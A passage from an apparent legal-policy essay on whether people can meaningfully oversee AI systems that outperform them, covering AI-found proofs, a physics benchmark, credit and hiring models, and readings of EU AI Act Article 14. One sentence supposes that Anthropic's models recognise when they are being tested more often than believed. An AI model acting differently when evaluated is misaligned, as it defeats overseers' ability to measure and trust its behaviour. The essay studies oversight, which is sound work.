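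According to the three researchers' account, quoted in Aaronson (2026), *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers carefully verified the proof, then simplified and clarified it. They could approve it because they understood it, even though they had not found it. Following a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so reviewers can still check the proofs of a system that is better than they are at finding them.

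*Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), on a related problem about spanning trees, describes a similar division of work. Claude Opus 5.5 discovered an initial algorithm, and the researchers simplified it, replaced one of its subroutines, verified the results and took full responsibility for them.

These papers probably overstate how well people can follow AI proofs, since researchers who could not make sense of a proof would have had no such paper to write. Moshkovitz had far more relevant experience than most reviewers and still struggled with the text of the Unique Games proof. A proof's readability depends partly on the system that writes it, much as an overseer's understanding of hiring software depends partly on the provider. A company could train its models to write proofs that specialists can follow, but Lean does not test for this.

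### When the reviewers' answers were wrong

In physics, the answer is often a number, and a reviewer can compare it with her own. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from experts in different areas of theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. With internet access, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right, at an average cost of less than $3.

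Chandra and colleagues first thought that Astra had made several more mistakes. They looked more closely, consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case. Leading physics tests seem to have had wider marking problems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who regraded such tests found the evaluations broken.

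An overseer who could overrule Astra and relied on the experts' original answers would have replaced correct results with wrong ones. Confidence in her own calculation is not enough to justify an override. If one in 50 of Astra's answers is wrong, her overrides will do more good than harm only if she is more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a correct one.

The experts' mistakes were discovered because two people, or a person and a machine, had solved the same problem separately, and physicists could check the calculations to see which was wrong. But if an expert and Astra had made the same mistake, Chandra and colleagues would have marked the answer correct and probably never looked at it again. *PHYRD* (2026), which describes another physics test, also points out that numerical agreement alone does not establish that an analytical argument is valid. This limitation matters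 most to a physicist who wants to use the same argument on a new problem.

Expert reviewers are more useful for weaker systems. In one problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, two of the other models used formulas for five dimensions, a mistake an expert would have noticed. Claude Opus 5.5 made subtler errors. It once used starting data from a published paper instead of the data specified in the question. A reviewer could have caught that by comparing the solution with the question, without redoing the calculation.

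### What understanding is for

Even a perfect checker would not satisfy many mathematicians. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026) is a declaration first signed by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of conceptual understanding and insight. They fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false answers will crowd out the slow work of explaining ideas, connecting them to earlier ones and teaching them to students.

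Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that what counts as understanding changes over time. No individual can fully absorb the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages. He expects communities of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs as they did this one, together and over years.

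Nguyen may turn out to be right about mathematics, but the declaration is useful for oversight law because it separates two reasons for wanting people to understand something. A reliable checker can replace a human reader if the aim is only to catch mistakes, but not if people are supposed to understand for some further reason. Article 14 mostly serves the first aim, since it treats oversight as a way to reduce risks. The demand for meaningful human control over weapons also has a further reason behind it. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a moral agent to take decisions about life and death, and a program would not meet that requirement even if it verified every target perfectly.

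There is some evidence that experts can learn from a system that is better than they are. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, developed a way to extract chess concepts from it, some of which seem to go beyond what human players knew. They taught these concepts to four top grandmasters using positions that illustrate them, and the grandmasters got better at solving such positions.

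This result is encouraging but limited. Four of the world's best players learned something about positions that researchers had selected for the purpose, which does not show that they could tell when AlphaZero was making a mistake, or that a club player would have learned anything. The spanning-tree papers are newer evidence that experts can learn an AI's ideas, though neither was a controlled experiment. In both chess and mathematics, people learn under unusually good conditions, because they can try an idea as often as they like and find out whether it works.

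### Hiring, medicine and targeting

Decisions about people lack some of the features that let mathematicians accept results they cannot follow. The table compares a formal proof with three decisions from earlier sections.

| | Formal proof | Hiring shortlist | Heart condition flagged from an ECG | Person on a target list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people define a correct answer exactly? | Yes | No | Largely | The law gives a test, but applying it takes judgement |
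| Can someone check one answer without trusting the system? | Yes, with a proof checker | Partly, with an interview | Yes, with an ultrasound scan | Sometimes, with other intelligence |
| Do mistakes come to light? | Often | Seldom, for rejected applicants | Yes, if the hospital follows up patients | Often not |
| Can people undo the harm? | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |

An employer could define a correct shortlist exactly, for example as the 20 applicants with the most years of experience, and engineers could prove that the program always produces that list. But no proof could settle the harder question of whether this is a sensible way to choose staff. Checking that the statement says what people meant is nearly all of the job in hiring, whereas in mathematics it is usually the smaller part.

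A proof also doesn't show that the facts it assumes about the world are true. A proof checker could confirm that the benefits agent's figure of €230 follows from the benefit rules and the salary in the old email, but not that the claimant still earned that salary.

However, engineers can prove useful properties of the software around an agent. For example, they could prove that the payment system never carries out a reduction without a caseworker's approval. The statement is short, the caseworker can understand it, and it holds whatever the agent does. They might also prove that a munition's software will not attack outside a set area. That proof would assume that the munition's location data is correct, and it would not protect civilians inside the area.

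Independent checking works less reliably for hiring decisions than for mathematical proofs. Two Lean kernels are useful together because they implement the same exact rules in separate code. Two hiring programs built on the same language model, or trained on the same employer's past decisions, could easily agree for the same bad reason. If a recruiter disagrees with a program about an applicant, she cannot do as the physicists did and recheck a calculation to find the error. She could interview the applicant, but if she rejects them, she may still not know how well they would have done the job.

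The idea of asking a system for something that a person can check, even if she could not have produced it, carries over more easily. The dosing tool already does this by showing the row of the guideline it used. A program that helps intelligence analysts could show the intercepted messages that led it to a name and leave out the score. The analyst would still have to know whether the messages are genuine and who was using the phone, and she would need far more than 20 seconds to check this.

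Medicine is the closest of the three to mathematics because a separate test can often show whether the AI is right. A cardiologist who cannot see what a neural network found in an ECG can order an ultrasound and base her diagnosis on that, though this does not help patients the network failed to flag. Where no such test exists, she has to rely on trials of the device, which give an error rate but no certainty about her patient.

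## Whether the duties can still be met when systems surpass their overseers

Most people in charge of an AI system, unlike the cardiologist with her ultrasound, have no separate test for checking its output, and a growing number oversee systems that do the job better than they do. Whether the law then demands something impossible depends on how each rule is worded and on what happens when nobody has the required understanding.

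### Nine rules compared

| Rule | Object of understanding | Who | Key words | If understanding is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN experts' text on autonomous weapons | Capabilities, limitations, anticipated effects | Not specified | "can be understood" | Nothing, since the text is not binding |
| The same text's prohibition | Effects of an attack | Anyone able to foresee them | "cannot be anticipated and limited" | The state may not use the weapon |
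| US Directive 3000.09 | Functioning, capabilities and limitations | Operators and commanders | "understand" | Officials can withhold approval, except for exempt weapons |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Relevant capacities and limitations, outputs | Overseer | "are enabled" to "properly understand" | Fine for the provider |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Whatever competent oversight requires | Overseer | "necessary competence" | Fine for the deployer |
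| GDPR, Article 22, with its guidelines | The relevant data | Reviewer | "competence to change the decision" | The decision counts as automated and is unlawful without an exception |
| California's regulations | How to interpret and use the output | Reviewer | "know" | The decision counts as automated, so the business owes notice and usually an opt-out |
| British draft guidance | Logic, outputs, limitations, risks | Reviewer | "understand" | The decision counts as automated, with safeguards for the person |
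| US medical software law | Basis of a recommendation | Health professional | "independently review" | The software counts as a device, and its maker generally needs evidence |

Nearly all of these rules require functional understanding, though the British draft goes a little further and includes a system's "logic". None of them penalises an individual who fails to understand. The rules that demand understanding most directly also tend to have the mildest consequences. "Know" in California and "understand" in Britain only determine which rules a business must follow, and the American directive is an internal Pentagon order. The AI Act carries large fines, but it only requires providers to enable understanding and deployers to choose competent people.

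A Californian lender can meet its duties by sending out notices, and a maker of medical software can do so by submitting test results, however far their systems surpass their overseers. The AI Act offers no such alternative, so a bank that admits that nobody understands its credit model still has to assign a competent overseer or stop using the model.

### The impossibility argument

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* contains the core of an argument that duties like these cannot be met. Organisations usually adopt a system because it outperforms their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it. Green borrows a phrase from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that automation can leave its human supervisor with "an impossible task". Applied to Article 14, the argument goes like this:

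1. The duty requires that an overseer can understand the system's relevant limitations.
2. Knowing a limitation requires telling good outputs from bad ones.
3. An overseer whom the system surpasses in its field cannot do that.
4. So nobody can meet the duty for such a system.

Suppose the bank officer described earlier now oversees a new model that predicts missed payments better than she or any of her colleagues can. If the argument is sound, no instructions or training could make her a lawful overseer.

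#### What the duty asks for

The bank's lawyers would first point to the words "relevant" and "proportionate". If the model decides only on loans of up to €2,000, the officer may not need to know how it performs on mortgages, or why it weighs one kind of debt more heavily than another. The two words reduce how much she must understand, and they mean she doesn't have to be able to match the model.

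Appeals to proportionality don't help with the failures that matter most, because they don't reveal unknown faults. If the model treats people with protected addresses as bad risks, that is a relevant limitation even if it affects only one applicant in 10,000. As a model improves, a growing share of its remaining mistakes will probably be ones its overseers would have made too.

#### Learning limits from results

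Knowing a system's limitations may require someone to tell its good outputs from its bad ones, but the overseer does not have to do this herself. Say the bank approves 10,000 loans and the model predicts that 500 borrowers will default. Two years later, 520 have defaulted. But among 400 borrowers who had recently become self-employed, the model predicted 20 defaults and there were 44. A statistician can find this pattern by comparing the predictions with what happened. The officer can then learn it from a one-page report, although she could not have picked out any of the 44 in advance.

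This is the best reply to the argument, but it works only if the outcomes of decisions become known. The bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could lend to 100 of them at random, but that would cost money, and so small a sample would reveal only common mistakes.

Rare failures are also hard to find by checking past results. A fault that affects one application in 10,000 may not appear in two years of results, and a single case will not show what caused it. The record also goes out of date. After a sharp rise in interest rates, the officer cannot tell from old results which applicants the model will misjudge.

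Tests are less informative when a system recognises that it is being tested, and Anthropic's models may do this more often than the company believes. Results from ordinary use would then be better evidence, but they would only show failures that somebody notices.

#### Checking an answer without being able to produce it

Green writes that evaluating an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. That is plausible when the system gives only a risk score, but not for every output. A mathematician can follow proofs she could never have found. If the credit model rejects an application because a payslip shows a lower income than the application form, the officer can compare the two documents.

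A system can also surpass its overseer on average and still lack a fact that she has. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, imagine software that estimates a treatment's risk by assuming that doctors can give a blood transfusion. If the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, the doctor has good reason to doubt the estimate, even if the software normally assesses risk better than she does. Similarly, the bank officer knows why an applicant's address field is blank.

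Checking stops working when the officer can't check the part in question. She may confirm that the payslip is accurate, but she still can't tell whether this applicant's risk is 0.3 or 0.5. People also tend to overestimate their ability to judge such outputs. Green cites research on London police who judged face matches to be correct three times as often as they really were, and on American judges who often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. As the credit model improves, the officer can override fewer correct outputs before her overrides make the decisions worse overall.

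The overseer would probably do best to override the model only when she has a specific fact that it lacked. This would keep her false overrides rare, but she would miss every error the model makes by misreading facts it had. Her information advantage may also shrink, because an AI agent that reads the applicant's letters could find out why the address is missing.

#### Narrowing the use

The bank could restrict the model to salaried applicants who want less than €10,000, switch it off when interest rates leave the range in its training data, and refer everyone else to the officer. Baum and colleagues propose setting limits on agents in advance, and argue that such oversight is compatible with Article 14. For example, they want an agent's reasons to be ones that can be put into words, which would help the overseer to interpret its output correctly, as the article requires.

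A limit set in advance works only if someone can describe what it should block. Engineers can stop an AI agent that manages benefits from reducing any payment without approval, because a reduction is easy to recognise. But a mistaken loan refusal looks exactly like a correct one, so no rule about actions can block only the mistaken refusals.

Nannini and colleagues think a later review is not enough for actions that can't be undone, such as sending money or emailing outsiders, if the remaining risk would be unacceptable. They suggest that software hold these actions until a person decides, while the agent continues with steps that don't depend on them. This saves time, but the person still needs some basis for deciding.

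Narrowing also has a drawback for the officer, who now sees only unusual applicants and has fewer ordinary cases to compare them with. Her skill at judging ordinary applicants may fade. If the bank later switches the model off because rates have moved, she will have to judge those applicants herself with little recent practice.

#### How much of the argument survives

The argument doesn't prove that overseers can never understand systems that surpass them. The officer can know the credit model's main limitations if it handles many similar cases, she learns the outcomes, and conditions stay roughly the same. The argument is much stronger for systems that rank job applicants or propose targets, where mistakes are seldom discovered and nobody can check the answers directly.

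Article 14 requires effective oversight, and Gaube and colleagues include the risks that human intervention introduces among those that oversight should reduce. But an officer who thoroughly understands the model's limitations may still add more errors than she removes. In that case the provider has enabled her to understand the system, as the law requires, but her oversight is not effective.

### The strict reading: no understanding, no use

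If nobody can properly understand a system's limitations, a court could hold that no one may lawfully use it for a high-risk purpose. The phrase "effectively overseen" supports that reading. Baum and Laux expect an overseer to be able to "substantially reduce AI-induced risks", and someone who cannot recognise a failure can hardly do that.

This reading would give developers a strong reason to build systems that people can understand, but it would sometimes keep a worse system in use. Suppose the bank's old scoring rules, which fit on a page, refuse 60 of every 1,000 people who would have repaid, and the new model refuses 20. If the bank kept the old rules because the officer understands them, it would refuse 40 more of these people. A similar choice in a hospital could lead to more deaths.

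Green argues that if an agency does not trust an algorithm to decide without frequent overrides, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. This is sound advice for bad systems, but less helpful for a system that is hard to understand yet measurably better than the alternatives. A strict reading of the oversight duties seems right where a mistake is grave and no one learns whether the decision was correct. It seems too demanding where, for example, a bank can show over many loans that its model makes fewer mistakes than the alternatives.

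### The lenient reading: documents and training are enough

On the lenient reading, the provider complies by supplying accurate instructions, and the bank complies by appointing a trained officer, even if she could never catch a mistake. The words "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" make this reading tempting for companies, and it is by far the cheapest.

It gives very little weight to the word "effectively". *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log may satisfy part of the Act's recording duty and still fail to support oversight, if nobody can use it to answer the question that matters for a particular decision. Bauer (2026) reports in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the European Commission took a similar view in draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Under the draft, a company cannot escape that classification by adding a person who cannot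 in practice overturn the output.

Green, who reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, warns that oversight that exists mainly on paper makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and moves the blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false face match, the companies behind the software blamed the officers who had used it. Although the police chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, he blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer.

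Elish (2019) calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it. Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water was escaping through a valve that had stuck open, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. Two weeks later, a newspaper blamed the accident on "human error" in a headline.

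Elish accepts that the operators' decision made the accident worse. But they acted on wrong information, and the plant's managers had ignored a recurring fault that helped to start the accident. An overseer who has a training certificate but no way to recognise a failure is in much the same position. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that arrangements with a human in the loop often fail for reasons outside that person's control, and urges lawmakers not to scapegoat the person.

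Organisations can also punish people for using their judgement. Crootof and colleagues describe an American algorithm that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. The company behind it insists that doctors make the decision. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution. This gives even a doctor who knows that the software can mistake cancer patients for drug seekers a reason to follow the score.

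Crootof and colleagues called the 2021 proposal for the AI Act an "anti-example". They objected that it emphasised the overseer's powers so heavily that it might overload her or set her up for blame, and that it required nobody to train her. Article 26 of the adopted Act meets the second objection by requiring deployers to ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. Their complaint that nobody is responsible for the human and the machine as one system still applies. The provider is responsible for the product and the deployer, such as a bank, for its staff, and each can blame the other for a failure. Laux and Ruschemeier also find that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

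### The substitutive reading: evidence instead of understanding

A third possibility is to let proof of good performance replace the overseer's understanding, as American law does for medical devices. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) makes the most general case for this. It argues that human oversight remains essential only as long as people are better than machines, or at least competitive, at some task, including monitoring. It applies this argument to company directors, who may already rely on subordinates if they have good-faith reasons for confidence in them. On this view, a bank's board need not follow its model's reasoning, just as it does not redo its accountants' sums.

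Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, notes that some aircraft manufacturers let the flight computer override the pilot to prevent human error. Laux thinks Article 14 might allow this for some steps in a complex system, because safety is also one of the article's aims.

The drafting history makes a broad version of this reading hard to defend. During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed that an overseer should not interfere if doing so "increases the risks or would negatively impact the performance" of the system. The adopted article contains no such exception, so a judge could conclude that lawmakers considered putting performance ahead of human intervention and decided against it.

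Accuracy is only one reason to have a person oversee a system. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles that lawmakers may want a human to play. The person may correct errors, keep things running when the machine fails, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects or take responsibility for it. She may also slow the process down, link the system to its users, preserve a job or merely show that somebody has done something. Evidence of a low error rate can make a person unnecessary for correcting errors, but it does not give a refused applicant a reason or satisfy someone who believes that a machine should not choose whom to kill.

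This objection matters more in the debate over weapons than under Article 14, which is mainly about reducing risks. Crootof and colleagues do not say which roles lawmakers should choose, and they disagree among themselves about how useful humans are. They advise deciding on the person's role first, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the person is succeeding at it.

This reading also has practical limits. A bank can measure defaults, but an employer has no comparable measure of how the people it rejected would have performed, so it would have little evidence to substitute for understanding the system. Test results also do not cover rare faults and new conditions, when a person who understood the system would be most useful.

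Functional understanding consists mostly of knowing a system's measured error rates, the groups it serves badly and the conditions under which the figures hold. Performance evidence can therefore supply much of what Article 14, as now written, requires, provided that it reaches the officer and comes with a statement of its limits. Letting the evidence replace the officer entirely would require an amendment.

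### How courts treat duties that nobody can perform

No court has ruled on Article 14, whose duties do not apply yet. Under an old maxim of Roman law, nobody is obliged to do the impossible, but courts have been reluctant to excuse people on this ground when they could have avoided the situation.

In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), for example, England's Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, experienced one, although she could not yet drive that well. Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a government that fails to recover unlawful subsidies can defend itself only by showing that recovery was absolutely impossible, and practical or political difficulties are not enough. In *Union Electric v EPA* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not reject a state's clean-air plan on the ground that a company considered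 its limits technologically infeasible. Congress had meant such limits to push industry into developing new technology.

These cases suggest that a bank would have a weak defence, because nothing forces it to use the model and it can always comply by choosing another. The provider can likewise decline to sell the system for credit decisions. A judge might still avoid the strict reading by interpreting "properly understand" as a standard people can meet, reasoning that lawmakers would have banned such systems openly if they had wanted to.

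Fault may matter more for fines. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that authorities can fine a company under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent breach. If courts apply the same principle to the AI Act, a provider could avoid a fine for a limitation that careful testing would not have found, but it could hardly avoid one if it sold a system knowing that it could not describe when the system fails.

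The officer has a better claim to be excused than either company, because she did not choose the model. Yet she may be the easiest person to discipline after a mistake. Civil law gives her a little indirect protection. According to Bauer, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, lets courts presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. An injured person then has less need to look for a human error.

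Courts also sometimes create contradictory duties. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It also required a list of warnings about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a tool cannot improve decisions if it is not allowed to change them. The court responded to its doubts about the software by telling judges to be careful, which is close to the lenient reading.

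### Checking the institution instead of the overseer

If a single overseer cannot provide the protection, other people might. Laux distinguishes overseers who help make a decision from those who review or audit it afterwards. An auditor can do her job without judging any particular applicant better than the credit model does, but she needs the statistical training to notice that recently self-employed borrowers default twice as often as predicted, and the power to make the bank respond.

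Laux assumes that auditors will also fail sometimes, through incompetence or bad incentives, and borrows remedies from democratic government. Officials have to justify their decisions, serve limited terms, decide in groups, work within limited powers, answer to courts and act in public. For AI, this could mean changing auditors regularly so that they don't become too friendly with a company that keeps hiring them, though Laux admits that frequent rotation would leave them less time to learn how the systems work. The rule that two people must confirm a face match looks weak as a form of group decision, because two people are almost always too few for their pooled judgement to be better than their individual judgement, so Laux would add a third person.

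Green wants the checks to come before an agency adopts a system. The agency would have to publish a report justifying the algorithm and giving evidence that the planned human oversight works. A benefits office, for example, could supply that evidence by testing whether its caseworkers catch planted errors. The public would then help decide whether to approve the system.

This is clearly better than assuming that trained people will cope, and it makes those who can refuse to buy the system responsible. It works best where everyone agrees on what counts as an error. Laux warns that reports about fairness or fundamental rights could create an illusion of certainty, because people disagree about what a good outcome is. Both proposals are also mainly about public institutions, so a private bank could ignore them unless lawmakers extended them. An auditor or review board, like the officer, will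 miss a fault that has never shown up in the data.

Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, starts from another weakness of oversight. People's ability to step in when an AI fails can't be seen while the AI works, and if the AI rarely fails, that ability fades from lack of use. Suppose a bank hires a consultancy to review its loan refusals with the help of AI, and the consultancy promises that its experts could take over if the AI failed. While the AI works, the reports look the same whether or not those experts could still do the reviews themselves.

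Bauer's answer is a financial pledge that the consultancy pays if its work fails. To make the bank whole on average, the pledge must satisfy

*L* ≥ *v* / *θ*

where *L* is the pledge, *v* is the bank's loss and *θ* is the probability that the bank can prove the failure. If the loss is €100,000 and the bank can prove 85 per cent of failures, the pledge has to be about €118,000. Proof becomes harder if the AI that checks the work is built on the same model as the AI that produced it, because the two make some of the same mistakes. If *θ* falls to 60 per cent, the pledge rises to about €167,000. The consultancy must also have the money to pay, and a court must be willing to enforce a payment larger than the loss.

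Bauer expects trouble on the last point. Courts that allow only compensation would enforce a payment of €100,000, which is never enough because proof is never certain. English courts may enforce more if the payment protects a legitimate interest, and Bauer estimates they might allow up to four times the loss. But Bauer knows of no court that has recognised preserving human skill as such an interest.

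The model also predicts that companies' expectations about enforcement will reinforce themselves. In Bauer's figures for England, if companies expect courts to enforce less than about 1.77 times the loss, too few pledges are large enough to show that a firm has kept its skills. Courts then see little skill to protect, and companies come to expect only plain compensation. If companies initially expect more than 1.77 times the loss, their expectations rise to the upper limit. Bauer calibrated these numbers from legal sources and earlier work rather than measuring them in real contracts, so the mechanism deserves more confidence than the 1.77 threshold.

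A pledge of this kind would give the consultancy a reason to keep its experts in practice, which neither a manual nor a certificate does. But it pays the bank, not the applicant whom the model wrongly refused. It also pays only when someone discovers and can prove the failure, and wrongly refused applicants seldom learn of the mistake.
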